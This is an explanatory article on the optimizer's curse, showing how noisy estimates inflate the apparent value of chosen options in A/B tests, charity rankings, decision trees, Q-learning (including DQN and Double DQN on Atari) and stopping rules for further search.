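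Statistical significance is often too strict a requirement for launching a change. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) compares two launch rules for changes whose true effects average zero. One rule launches any change with a positive posterior mean, and the other only those with a positive effect that is significant at the 5% level. If the true effects and the noise have the same standard deviation, the paper's formula implies that the significance rule captures 38% as much value as the posterior-mean rule.

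Correcting for the number of candidates can make this worse. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For the ten changes in the worked example, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81. The agent then acts in about one batch in thirty, and its average gain falls to 0.04. The correction is designed to limit the chance of any false positive, not to maximize expected value, which is the agent's goal.

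Kessler and colleagues also tested posterior means on thousands of past A/B tests at Amazon, after estimating the prior from earlier tests. They split the data from each test, using one part to choose changes and the other to measure how good the choices were. With the same number of launches, choosing the changes with the highest posterior means gave better results than choosing those with the strongest statistical significance. The average gain was between 19% and 29%, depending on the outcome measured and how they split the data, and three of the four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. Their normal prior didn't fit the data well, so the method can be useful even when the prior is only approximately right. But because the number of launches was fixed, this comparison can't show how many changes Amazon should have launched.

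Berman and colleagues warn that some corrections for the winner's curse remove bias but make estimates more variable, and some produce confidence intervals that are too wide. A manager who requires the whole interval to lie above the threshold may then reject a beneficial change.

How cautious to be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a candidate either works or doesn't. Acting on one that doesn't work loses $L$, and acting on one that does gains $G$. If $p$ is the probability that it works given the evidence, acting is worthwhile when $pG > (1-p)L$, or

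$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If a useless change loses 1 and a good one gains 4, the agent should act whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain, that chance should be above 95%. A person who approves or rejects an agent's proposals must weigh the same possible loss and gain.

The agent may also be able to postpone the decision and collect more data. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) proves that, for a wide range of costs, the best policy still consists of thresholds on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the candidate works than if it doesn't. If the agent acts only when this ratio is at least 20, its chance of acting on a given useless candidate is at most 5%, no matter when it stops testing.

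More data can reduce both kinds of mistake. Berman and Van den Bulte recommend considering two-stage tests with several variations instead of a basic A/B test. In the worked example, measuring all ten changes twice and averaging the results would halve the noise variance. This would lower the right threshold from 1 to 0.5 and raise the average gain per batch from 0.21 to 0.34.

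## Can an uncertain option wrongly displace a well-understood default?

A hospital considering a new drug usually compares it with the standard treatment, whose value it also has to estimate, rather than with a fixed number. It can estimate the standard treatment's value precisely because thousands of patients have already had it, whereas each new drug may have been tested in only one small trial. The standard treatment is the hospital's *default*, the option it takes if it chooses nothing else. When estimates differ this much in precision, shrinkage can change how the options rank, and an agent that relies on raw estimates may give up a good default for something worse.

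### How unequal precision reverses the ranking

Suppose the true values of all the options have a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean of each option is then its estimate multiplied by its own shrinkage factor. Option A can lead option B on raw estimates and still be the worse choice, which happens when

$$V_A > V_B \quad\text{but}\quad a_A V_A < a_B V_B .$$

Let A be a new option whose estimate has a noise standard deviation of 2, so that $a_A = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$. Let B be the default, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so that $a_B = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. If the agent estimates A at 3 and B at 1, the posterior means are 0.6 and 0.8. A seems to be worth 2 more than the default, but the agent should expect to lose 0.2 by switching. To deserve the switch, A would need an estimate above 4, four times the default's. (If the default's noise fell to zero, its value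 would be a fixed bar.)

The risk of a wrong switch is greater when several noisy options compete with the default. The table assumes that the challengers are like A, with independent errors, and that the agent estimates the default at 1. A switch is wrong if the naive agent picks a challenger whose posterior mean is below the default's, which is 0.8.

| Number of challengers | Average estimate of the leading challenger | Chance of a wrong switch | Average value, naive agent | Average value, agent that shrinks |
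|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 29% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 59% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 67% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 32% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The leading challenger's estimate rises with each challenger added, but the default's estimate stays at 1 because the agent didn't pick the default for its score. An agent that ignored the challengers would get 0.80, which is more than the naive agent gets in the first three rows.

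With thirty challengers, wrong switches become rarer, as they did with a fixed bar, because the challenger with the highest estimate is often better than the default. But when ten challengers are all worth exactly zero, at least one has a higher estimate than the default 98% of the time.

### Why the estimated gain over the default is inflated

Organisations often want to know how much a decision analysis gained them. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer’s curse* defines the "value added" as the estimated value of the best option minus the estimated value of the default that the organisation would have chosen without the analysis. Write $c$ for the chosen option and $d$ for the default. The error in the value added is

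$$(V_c - V_d) - (\mu_c - \mu_d) \;=\; (V_c - \mu_c) - (V_d - \mu_d).$$

The last term averages zero if the default's estimate is unbiased, because the organisation settled on the default before seeing any estimates. On average, the estimated value added is therefore too high by the same amount as the new choice's estimate. This error is much larger as a proportion of the value added than of the new choice's total value. If the default is worth 100 and the organisation values its new choice at 110 when it is worth 105, the estimate is about 5% too high, but the value added is twice what it should be.

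The estimated value added also can't be negative as long as the default is among the options, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the default's. If there are three equally good options, one of them the default, the estimated value added averages 0.85 times the noise's standard deviation, even though the real gain is zero. Adding up many decisions doesn't cancel the error, because a hundred such analyses would appear to have gained 85 standard deviations in total.

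Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, estimated from the company's records that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the period. To the extent that these records hold estimates made at the time of each decision rather than measured results, the total includes every project's overestimate.

### A simulation with grounded and speculative charities

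In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that ranks 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. When the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50, the evaluator overestimated its top charity by about 50 lives in the median run. It still picked the truly best charity slightly more than half the time.

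In the next version, 15 of the charities were "speculative" and 15 were "grounded". Both groups' true effects came from the same distribution, but the errors in the speculative charities' estimates had a standard deviation of 200, four times that of the grounded ones. Over ten thousand runs, the naive ranking put a speculative charity first 93% of the time, and its order for the best-looking speculative charity and the best-looking grounded one was wrong about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

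The factor of two follows from the shrinkage formula, which gives these averages:

| Group | Noise standard deviation | Shrinkage factor | Top estimate in the group | True value of that charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 grounded charities | 50 | 0.8 | 194 | 155 |
| 15 speculative charities | 200 | 0.2 | 388 | 78 |

The two groups contain equally good charities, but the evaluator can't tell which of the speculative ones are good, so its top choice among them is closer to a random pick.

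After titotal applied the shrinkage factors, the ranking favoured a grounded charity 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time. Following this ranking also saved the most lives, but with these numbers it could do only slightly better than ignoring the speculative group, because a speculative charity seldom scores four times as high as the best grounded one. A well-understood option isn't necessarily a good one. As titotal points out, you can be extremely certain that buying yourself an Xbox will save no lives.

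In further experiments, titotal changed the assumptions one at a time. With 30 speculative charities, a pessimistic evaluator had to underestimate every charity by about 350 lives before its forecast for the winner was accurate. But subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change their order, so if some charities had noisier estimates than others, the evaluator would still pick those.

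Correlated errors helped more. As the charities shared more of their error, the overestimate shrank and the top charity saved more lives. This protects a default only if the default shares the error too. Suppose ten new treatments, all with a true value of zero, depend on one biological theory that the standard treatment doesn't need, and an error about the theory accounts for all of the noise in their estimates. If the default's estimate is 1, the chance that at least one new treatment is estimated above it is 31%, compared with 98% if the errors were independent. But when one estimate exceeds the default's, all ten do, and the agent may mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

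When true effects had very long tails, like those in Bing's experiments, the overestimate became small, because the best charity was usually so much better than the others that ordinary errors didn't stop it from ranking first.

Splitting the money among the top few charities reduced the overestimate, but it also saved fewer lives when all estimates were equally noisy. Splitting helped when one charity was, unknown to the donor, ten times as uncertain as the others, because some of the money then went to charities it had wrongly outranked. It didn't help when the noise varied smoothly across the charities.

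Better measurement helped far more than any of this. Reducing the error from 200 to 50 for all 30 charities raised the true value of the top pick from 85 to 181 lives per million dollars. By titotal's calculation, an evaluator with $100 million to give away could spend up to $53 million of it on the research without saving fewer lives.

### Karnofsky's case for discounting weak evidence

The best-known argument for applying this to real decisions is Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, an organization he co-founded that recommends charities to donors. He was replying to people who multiply several rough guesses together, get a huge value per dollar, and conclude that a charity must be excellent even if the estimate is far off.

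One of the examples is a choice between a new restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, but a ranking by raw averages puts the new one first. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with the problem by computing

$$\text{rating} = \frac{v}{v+m}\,R + \frac{m}{v+m}\,C,$$

where $v$ is the number of reviews, $R$ their average, $C$ the average across the site (3.66 at the time) and $m$ a constant that the site had set at 10. In effect, each beer starts with ten imaginary average reviews. This is shrinkage with $a = v/(v+m)$. Two beers with the restaurants' reviews would get ratings of 3.97 and 4.70, so the well-reviewed one would win easily.

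Karnofsky also objects to the habit of multiplying an ambitious estimate by some cautious-looking figure such as 10%. A flat discount ignores how weak the evidence is and how far the estimate lies from the prior. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth $X$, but so roughly that the error also has a standard deviation of $X$. The posterior mean is

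$$\frac{X}{X^2+1},$$

which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and about 0.01 for an estimate of 100. The more extravagant the claim, the less it should move the agent away from its default. With a flat discount, by contrast, a large enough claim could displace any default, even if the agent multiplied it by 0.0001.

This last result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting toward a prior, but argued that the right prior for such extreme cases is neither normal nor log-normal. If the prior has long enough tails, the posterior mean falls much more slowly as the claim grows, or may even rise. The restaurant example depends less on these assumptions because it involves no unusual claims.

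Ranking charities by raw estimates also discourages careful measurement. A charity that looks good on a rough calculation has little to gain from measuring more carefully and could lose its lead, so Karnofsky expects charities to stay vague if donors rank them this way.

An uncertain option can still win. Karnofsky gives much more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In the worked example, a second independent estimate of 3 for option A would halve the noise variance, raise the shrinkage factor from 0.2 to one third and bring the option's posterior mean to 1.0, above the default's 0.8.

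### Should both options have the same prior?

The worked example gives A and the default the same prior mean. This assumption strongly affects the result, because with a shrinkage factor of 0.2, the prior mean makes up four fifths of the weight in A's posterior mean. If new options like A average 0.25 instead of 0, A's posterior mean rises to 0.8 and the two options are tied. At any higher average, the agent should switch.

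Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, shows that this can matter in practice. The paper uses data from the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how well children from low-income families do as adults, depending on the American neighbourhood where they grew up. Estimates are noisy for neighbourhoods with few such children, and poor children tend to do better in those neighbourhoods. A method that shrinks all estimates toward one common mean therefore pulls the noisy ones too far down. For a few of the 15 measures Chen examined, choosing neighbourhoods by these shrunk estimates gave worse results than using the raw ones.

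The remedy was to shrink each estimate toward the average of neighbourhoods with similarly precise estimates. In a test that imitated a real programme for choosing neighbourhoods in Seattle, the median improvement over standard shrinkage was 3.2 times the gain of standard shrinkage over raw estimates. For the measure the programme actually used, the problem was mild, and even standard shrinkage beat the raw estimates.

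The spread of true values can also differ between groups. If new options have the same mean as the default but a prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, A's shrinkage factor is 0.5 and its posterior mean is 1.5, well above the default's. Large noise alone therefore doesn't justify discounting an option heavily.

### The prior is itself a guess

An analyst can estimate a prior for neighbourhoods or beers from data on thousands of them. Chris Smith, who worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that donors comparing causes usually can't, because nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programmes and many causes are new. A "wrong-way reduction", a term from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a neat solution that requires something people don't have. Smith writes that "a state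 of ignorance is not a probability distribution", so these donors lack the prior that the solution requires.

A comment by David Barry on Karnofsky's post shows how much can depend on the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness. Barry took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this put it among the best 5% of charities working on the disease. If the middle 95% of those charities differ by a factor of 10 in cost-effectiveness, the typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical one does so for about $4,500. Donors who disagree about the spread could reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same estimate.

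Karnofsky concedes much of this, saying that a formal adjustment is rarely reasonable for charities and recommending an intuitive prior that others can criticise. Chris Smith finds that odd, because anyone who could describe their prior could also calculate with it. Smith would rather call the process ordinary critical thinking than a Bayesian adjustment.

The objection is a good argument against precise corrected figures, but a weaker defence of raw estimates. Taking raw estimates at face value amounts to assuming a very wide prior, which is also a guess and usually a poor one. Karnofsky makes a similar reply to people who say their prior is too vague to matter. He says they have seen the results of their own past actions, which is some evidence about what to expect.

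The agent can check whether its choice depends on the guess. The well-reviewed beer ranks first for any value of $m$ above 0.7, so the order is the same whether the site uses 5, 10 or 50. In the example of A and the default, moving one prior mean by a quarter of a standard deviation changes which option ranks first. An agent in that position shouldn't put much trust in either ranking, but it also has little to lose from either choice, since the posterior means are nearly equal.

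When the agent is also unsure how much noise there is, a spectacular result can be a reason for caution. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success tends to come from settings where early luck makes later success more likely. Luck can matter more than merit in those settings, so the most successful performers aren't the ones to copy.

### Trying an option for what it teaches

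If the agent will face the same choice again, an option with a lower posterior mean can be the better one to try. Option A's posterior mean is 0.6, but its true value is still very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Trying A once instead of the default loses 0.2 on average. If the trial reveals A's true value, the agent can keep A when it is better than the default and go back when it isn't. This gains about 0.27 on average each time the choice comes up again, so one repetition is enough to make up for the expected loss.

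The benefit shrinks quickly when the trial is less informative. If the trial produces another estimate just as noisy as the first, the gain per repetition falls to about 0.07, and the agent needs about three repetitions to make up for the loss from the trial. If the agent never observes the outcome, or can't return to the default, there is no such benefit. Chris Smith therefore recommends funding some projects whose effects show up soon, partly to learn how much to trust the models behind the estimates.

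This is a reason to run a trial of A, preferably a small one. It doesn't justify adopting A everywhere on the basis of its raw estimate of 3, and it doesn't increase the expected gain from A for an agent that will choose only once.

### Does discounting favour the status quo?

Estimates of a default's value are usually more precise than estimates of a new option's, because people have already used the default. A rule that marks down uncertain options will therefore tend to keep things as they are. Because an agent seldom learns what it missed by rejecting an option, it may never discover that its prior for new options was too pessimistic. Karnofsky recognises this risk, warning that too strong a prior amounts to ignoring new evidence.

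Correct shrinkage doesn't always favour the default, though, because it moves estimates toward the prior mean, which raises any that start below it. Suppose the default is bad, with a precise estimate of −1, and the noisy challenger has an estimate of −2. With the same shrinkage factors as before, their posterior means are −0.8 and −0.4, so the agent should switch even though the challenger's raw estimate is lower. An agent that relied on raw estimates would wrongly keep the default, and so would one that always discounted uncertain options.

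## Does an inflated later choice mislead an earlier one?

Many decisions lead to further decisions. A company that picks a city for a new shop must then pick a site there. Agents usually plan such decisions backwards. The agent estimates the value of each final option, treats the highest estimate in each branch as the value of that branch, and picks the branch with the highest value. The overestimate of the best final option therefore becomes part of the branch's estimated value, and it can lead the agent into the wrong branch even if it doesn't affect the final choice.

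Suppose city A has one available site, which the company knows to be worth $0.5 million. City B has ten sites, all truly worth nothing, and the noise in the company's estimates has a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest of the ten estimates averages $1.54 million, so city B looks three times as good as city A. If the company chooses city B for this reason, it loses $0.5 million whichever site it picks there, since all ten are equally good.

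| Sites in city B | Noise standard deviation ($ million) | Average apparent value of city B ($ million) | Chance of choosing city B | Average loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.54 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 21% | 0.10 |

A branch gains more from the overestimate if it has more options or noisier estimates. The company should therefore shrink the estimates before it takes the highest one. This keeps the sites in the same order but lowers city B's value, while city A's doesn't change.

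Having many sites to choose from can also be a real advantage. If the true values of city B's sites averaged zero but had a standard deviation of $1 million, the best-looking site would have an average posterior mean of $1.09 million, and city B would usually be the right choice. If the company could learn the sites' true values after choosing the city but before choosing the site, it would actually gain $1.54 million on average from choosing city B, the same figure that was an overestimate in the first example.

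### Good local choices, inflated total

With no chance events along the way, choosing a city and then a site is equivalent to choosing among eleven sites at once. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, study plans that also involve chance. In their example, each school district will use whichever of two methods of teaching mathematics seems to work better there. Gelman's *The optimizer’s curse* draws the same problem as a tree whose first node is a chance event that determines the district. Each district then has a choice between two methods, each with an uncertain result.

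In the tree, picking the better method in each district is a separate problem from estimating the average score nationwide if every district does so. Averaging the winning estimates overstates the national average even if every district chooses as well as it can.

Suppose the methods are equally good everywhere, and each estimate has a noise standard deviation of 5 points. The higher of the two estimates is then 2.8 points too high on average. Averaging over 1,000 districts doesn't remove this error, because the errors in the higher estimates are mostly positive and so don't cancel out. It only makes the inflated average more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 points. If the education ministry could adopt a national curriculum that it knows would raise scores by 2 points, it would almost certainly reject it in favour of local choice, which wouldn't raise scores at all. The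 company in the shop example was more likely to avoid this mistake by luck, though its chance was still small.

Rogard and colleagues simulated 20 districts with three observations of each method per district. A bootstrap correction and Bayesian shrinkage reduced the bias in the tree's value by similar amounts, but shrinkage didn't always lead to better choices within the districts.

### How the overestimate builds up over many steps

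In Q-learning, a computer program learns the values of actions from experience. After each action, the program moves that action's estimated value toward the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated value among the actions now available, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Because every update includes the highest of several noisy estimates, an overestimate at one step raises the estimates for earlier steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates this problem with the optimizer's curse.

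Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the effect can be. If $n$ actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, one update overestimates by an average of

$$\gamma c, \qquad c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

Overestimates are largest when several actions are about equally good. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected them to cause more trouble in navigation, where this is often the case, than in games with few good moves.

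Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and has five possible moves at each step. With errors of up to 0.15, $c$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the last move before the goal is worth 1, the move before that 0.95, and the one before that about 0.90. With the full overestimate at every step, the second-last move seems to be worth 0.95 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.045, and the third-last 0.95 × (1.045 + 0.1) = 1.088. The estimated values now rise with distance from the goal, so the robot may move away from it. Under these worst-case assumptions, Thrun and Schwartz prove that Q-learning should fail whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$, which is 0.91 here.

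But lowering $\gamma$ also makes the values of successive moves nearly equal far from the goal, so a smaller overestimate can reverse their order. Even if the program has learned every later value correctly, it needs errors below 0.0094 to learn a 60-step route with five moves per step.

Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using six ways of representing the values. The most successful of these failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With another representation, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no route could be worth more than 1.

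More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Faithful Decoding* (2026) reports that, in a calculation of market prices, repeated updates with a similar upward bias settled above the correct values whatever the initial setting. Even when Q-learning converges to the right values, overestimates can last longer than underestimates. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, proves that positive errors can have a slower guaranteed rate of decay than negative ones. The proof only gives upper bounds on the errors, but Lee also constructs examples in which the difference occurs.

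### Uniform and uneven overestimates

If every value is too high by the same amount, the actions keep the same ranking and the agent behaves no worse. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) accept this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, but point out that overestimates normally differ between states and actions. When an agent passes uneven overestimates back from later states to earlier ones, it learns the wrong relative values, which determine the actions it chooses.

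The size of the overestimate can depend heavily on how noisy the estimates are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which a firm chooses whether to replace an engine, and the better choice is worth 0.231 more than the other. The higher estimate exceeds the better choice's true value by an average of only 0.00001 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, but by 0.18 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Two branches that both ended in this decision could therefore seem to differ in value by 0.18 only because the firm had better data about one of them.

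In a single choice, an agent rarely picks an option that is much worse than the best one. But *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that a clearly worse action can look best if it leads to a region where the values are highly biased.

### The Atari experiment

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice using DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN and these games are now mainly of historical interest as tests of ability, but the experiment let the researchers compare estimates with actual results.

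During training, the researchers regularly recorded the average value that DQN assigned to its preferred actions. After training, they ran the best strategy DQN had learned and added up the discounted rewards that followed each state it visited. Without bias, the final estimates should have matched these totals. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts.

In two of the games, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates rose so steeply that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and DQN's scores fell as this began. The timing alone doesn't prove that overestimation caused the fall, since such training can be unstable for other reasons. Better evidence comes from Double DQN, which differs from DQN only in using one network to pick the next action and an older copy to value it. Its estimates were much closer to the true values, and its learning was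 more stable. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

The effect differed between games. The score rose from 70% to 180% in *Asterix* but fell from 63% to 21% in *Centipede*. In *Pong*, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

Later work confirms the overestimation but gives a more complicated account of its harm. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, because its second network is only a delayed copy of the first. The paper's method, which trains two sets of value estimates, reduced the overestimate in 42 games and scored better than Double DQN in 47.

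Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, argue that picking the highest of several noisy estimates explains only part of the instability. They describe a feedback loop that starts when an action earns a reward. The network raises the value of that action and, because successive screens look alike, also raises the value of repeating it on the next screen. The program is then more likely to treat the repeat as the best next move, which raises the first value again. If the program keeps relearning from the same rewarded action, its value can approach $r/(1-\gamma)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, that is 100 times the reward.

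### A choice that defeats both Q-learning and its correction

In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) use a small game to show why the difference in bias between branches matters. The player first goes left, right or down. Going down ends the game with no reward. Going left or right leads to a second choice among several actions, each giving a random reward.

In one simulated version, the left side has ten actions that pay −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The right side has five actions that pay 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so going right is worth 0.09 and going left −0.09. The table shows the average apparent value of each side if the player tries every action equally often and then passes the highest average reward back to the first choice.

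| Tries per action | Apparent value of left | Apparent value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Both sides are overestimated, but the left side is overestimated far more. The right side looks better on average only after nearly 1,100 tries of every action. The bias shrinks slowly because halving it requires four times as many tries.

The usual correction, *Double Q-learning*, separates picking an action from valuing it, as cross-fitting does. Döring and colleagues point out that it can underestimate both sides of the game, so that each seems worth less than zero. The player then goes down, although going right is better. Q-learning and Double Q-learning can therefore prefer different wrong actions in the same game.

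They found a similar pattern in a grid of 16 squares with a goal worth 1 and a false goal worth 0.65. In one region, each step gave a reward of either 2 or −2.1 with equal probability, for an average loss of 0.05. Q-learning overestimated the actions that led into this region and spent much of its time there. Double Q-learning underestimated instead, and the false goal and the noisy region distorted its values differently. The team's method had much less bias than either. It mixes the two, correcting more strongly for actions whose returns vary more than those of the alternatives.

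### When underestimation misleads

An agent can take the wrong branch because it underestimates the value of the right one. Suppose a branch ends in a choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, and the alternative to the branch is worth exactly 0.8. The agent has two independent estimates of each action's value, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.

If the agent uses one set of estimates to pick an action and the other to value it, it picks the better action 76% of the time, so it estimates the branch's value at 0.76 on average, which is less than 0.8. But when it reaches the branch, it can average both sets of estimates, which raises its chance of picking the better action to 84% and makes the branch worth 0.84. Using the highest averaged estimate as the branch's value would give 1.08, which is less accurate than 0.76 but, like the true value, is above 0.8.

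Double Q-learning's bias also depends on the number of actions. In simulations with many actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that Double Q-learning underestimated the best action's value, while most of the other methods overestimated it.

Reducing the overestimate therefore doesn't reliably improve decisions. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave their two sets of estimates entirely separate networks, the program often underestimated values. It still beat Double DQN by 23%, but the version with shared layers beat it by 31%. Also training the separate networks on separate data lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. These changes also affect how well the networks learn, so underestimation itself may not have caused the lower scores.

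### Deliberate optimism is different

Some learning programs are designed to overrate actions they have seldom tried. They add a bonus to the estimated value of each such action, so that they try it and learn its actual value. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. Researchers call this "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing a deliberate bonus with the overestimate that comes from taking the highest estimate. A deliberate bonus goes to the actions the program has most to learn about. The accidental overestimate appears only after the program has updated its values, and it can favour an action that leads to many similar options or to very random rewards, whether or not there is anything useful to learn there. The program can also leave a deliberate bonus out when it forecasts its results, but it doesn't know how much to subtract for an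 accidental overestimate.

Accidental overestimation can still help a program that learns by trial and error, provided it can choose again. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that early overestimation encouraged exploration in a small test problem, and that the error disappeared when the method gradually stopped using the maximum. In simulated robot tasks, *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) found that whether overestimation or underestimation gave better results depended on the task.

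## Does an inflated best-so-far make an agent stop deliberating too early?

An agent that examines its options one at a time has to decide whether to act on its *incumbent*, the best option so far, or spend more effort on analysis in the hope of finding something better. Selection inflates the incumbent's estimated value, which makes an improvement look less likely than it is. But the estimation noise behind this inflation can also make the agent expect too much from further search, so it may stop too early or too late.

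### The stopping rule

*Rational metareasoning* is the theory of choosing which computations to run. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each simulation of the storm improves the decision but takes time. The value of a computation is the improvement the agent expects in its decision if it runs that computation and continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act on the option that looks best. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2015) treats the value of computation as the difference between thinking and acting now. One example is a Mars rover planning its route while a sandstorm approaches.

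Under this rule, the value of stopping is the reward the agent currently expects from its best option. Callaway and colleagues note that this matches the real reward on average if the agent's model is unbiased. That condition holds for an agent with accurate posterior means, but not for one that takes its highest raw estimate at face value. Agents can also stop too early for unrelated reasons. They may consider only the next computation when changing the decision would take two, or, as *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) describes, draw wrong conclusions from earlier searches that ended at the first good result.

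Suppose the true values of new candidates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent pays 0.05 to examine one and learn its true value. If the incumbent is worth $x$, the expected gain from one more candidate is

$$E[\max(v-x,\,0)] = \varphi(x) - x\,(1-\Phi(x)),$$

where $v$ is the new candidate's value and $\varphi$ is the normal density. For an incumbent worth 1.0, the gain is about 0.083, so the agent should continue. If an earlier noisy estimate has convinced it that the incumbent is worth 1.5, it expects a gain of only 0.029 and stops.

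The gain equals the cost when $x$ is about 1.26, which *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) calls the "fair-cap value". With an unlimited supply of candidates, the best policy is to continue until one is worth at least that much, as the economist Martin Weitzman worked out in the 1970s. On average, this takes 9.6 more candidates here and ends with one worth 1.73, or 1.26 after costs. An agent that stops at 1.0 loses an average of 0.26.

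The same overestimate of 0.5 would not change the decision of an agent whose incumbent was really worth 0.5 or 1.4. The agent would correctly continue in the first case and stop in the second. The overestimate matters only if it raises the incumbent's estimated value from below 1.26 to above it.

*Bayesian optimisation* programs search for the best settings of an expensive process, and they use a similar expected gain to choose what to test next. When the tests are noisy, the natural incumbent, or value to beat, is the best result observed so far, which is subject to the optimizer's curse. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports that some researchers use the best posterior mean instead. Its own method uses a deliberately optimistic incumbent to keep estimates of further gains conservative.

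### Why the agent may search too long instead

In the example so far, examining a new candidate revealed its true value. Usually the agent gets only another noisy estimate. If it takes future estimates at face value too, it expects the next lucky score to be a real improvement.

When all the estimates are equally precise and share a prior, this second error is larger. Shrinkage multiplies the difference between any two estimates by $a$, so it also multiplies the expected gain by $a$. An agent that uses raw estimates throughout therefore overestimates the gain from one more candidate by a factor of $1/a$, even though its incumbent is inflated. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, $a$ is 0.5. With an incumbent estimated at 1.5, the agent expects to gain 0.105 when it should expect 0.052.

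The table compares three agents in this situation. The second knows how much to expect from future candidates but doesn't shrink its incumbent's estimate.

| What the agent takes at face value | Estimate at which it stops | Average number of candidates examined | Average true value of its choice | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.53 | 7.2 | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| The incumbent's estimate only | 0.77 | 3.4 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
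| All estimates, including future ones | 2.00 | 12.8 | 1.32 | 0.68 |

The third agent ends up with the best option but deliberates too long to find it. Which mistake an agent makes depends mainly on where its expectations about new candidates come from. If it infers them from the spread of past scores, it tends to search too long, because noise widens that spread. If it knows from measured results how good such candidates are, but compares them with the incumbent's raw score, it tends to stop too early. The same tends to happen if it scored the incumbent with a rough calculation but will measure new candidates carefully.

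Two methods from 2025 apply this kind of rule to language models that write several answers and keep the one with the highest score from a *reward model*, a program trained to rate answers. Kalayci and colleagues matched the scores achieved by generating a fixed number of answers, while generating 15% to 35% fewer. *BEACON*, by Wan, Xu and colleagues, estimates the mean and spread of the scores as the answers arrive. Both methods treat a higher score as a better answer, so they should tend to generate more answers than the real gain in quality justifies, to the extent that the scores contain noise.

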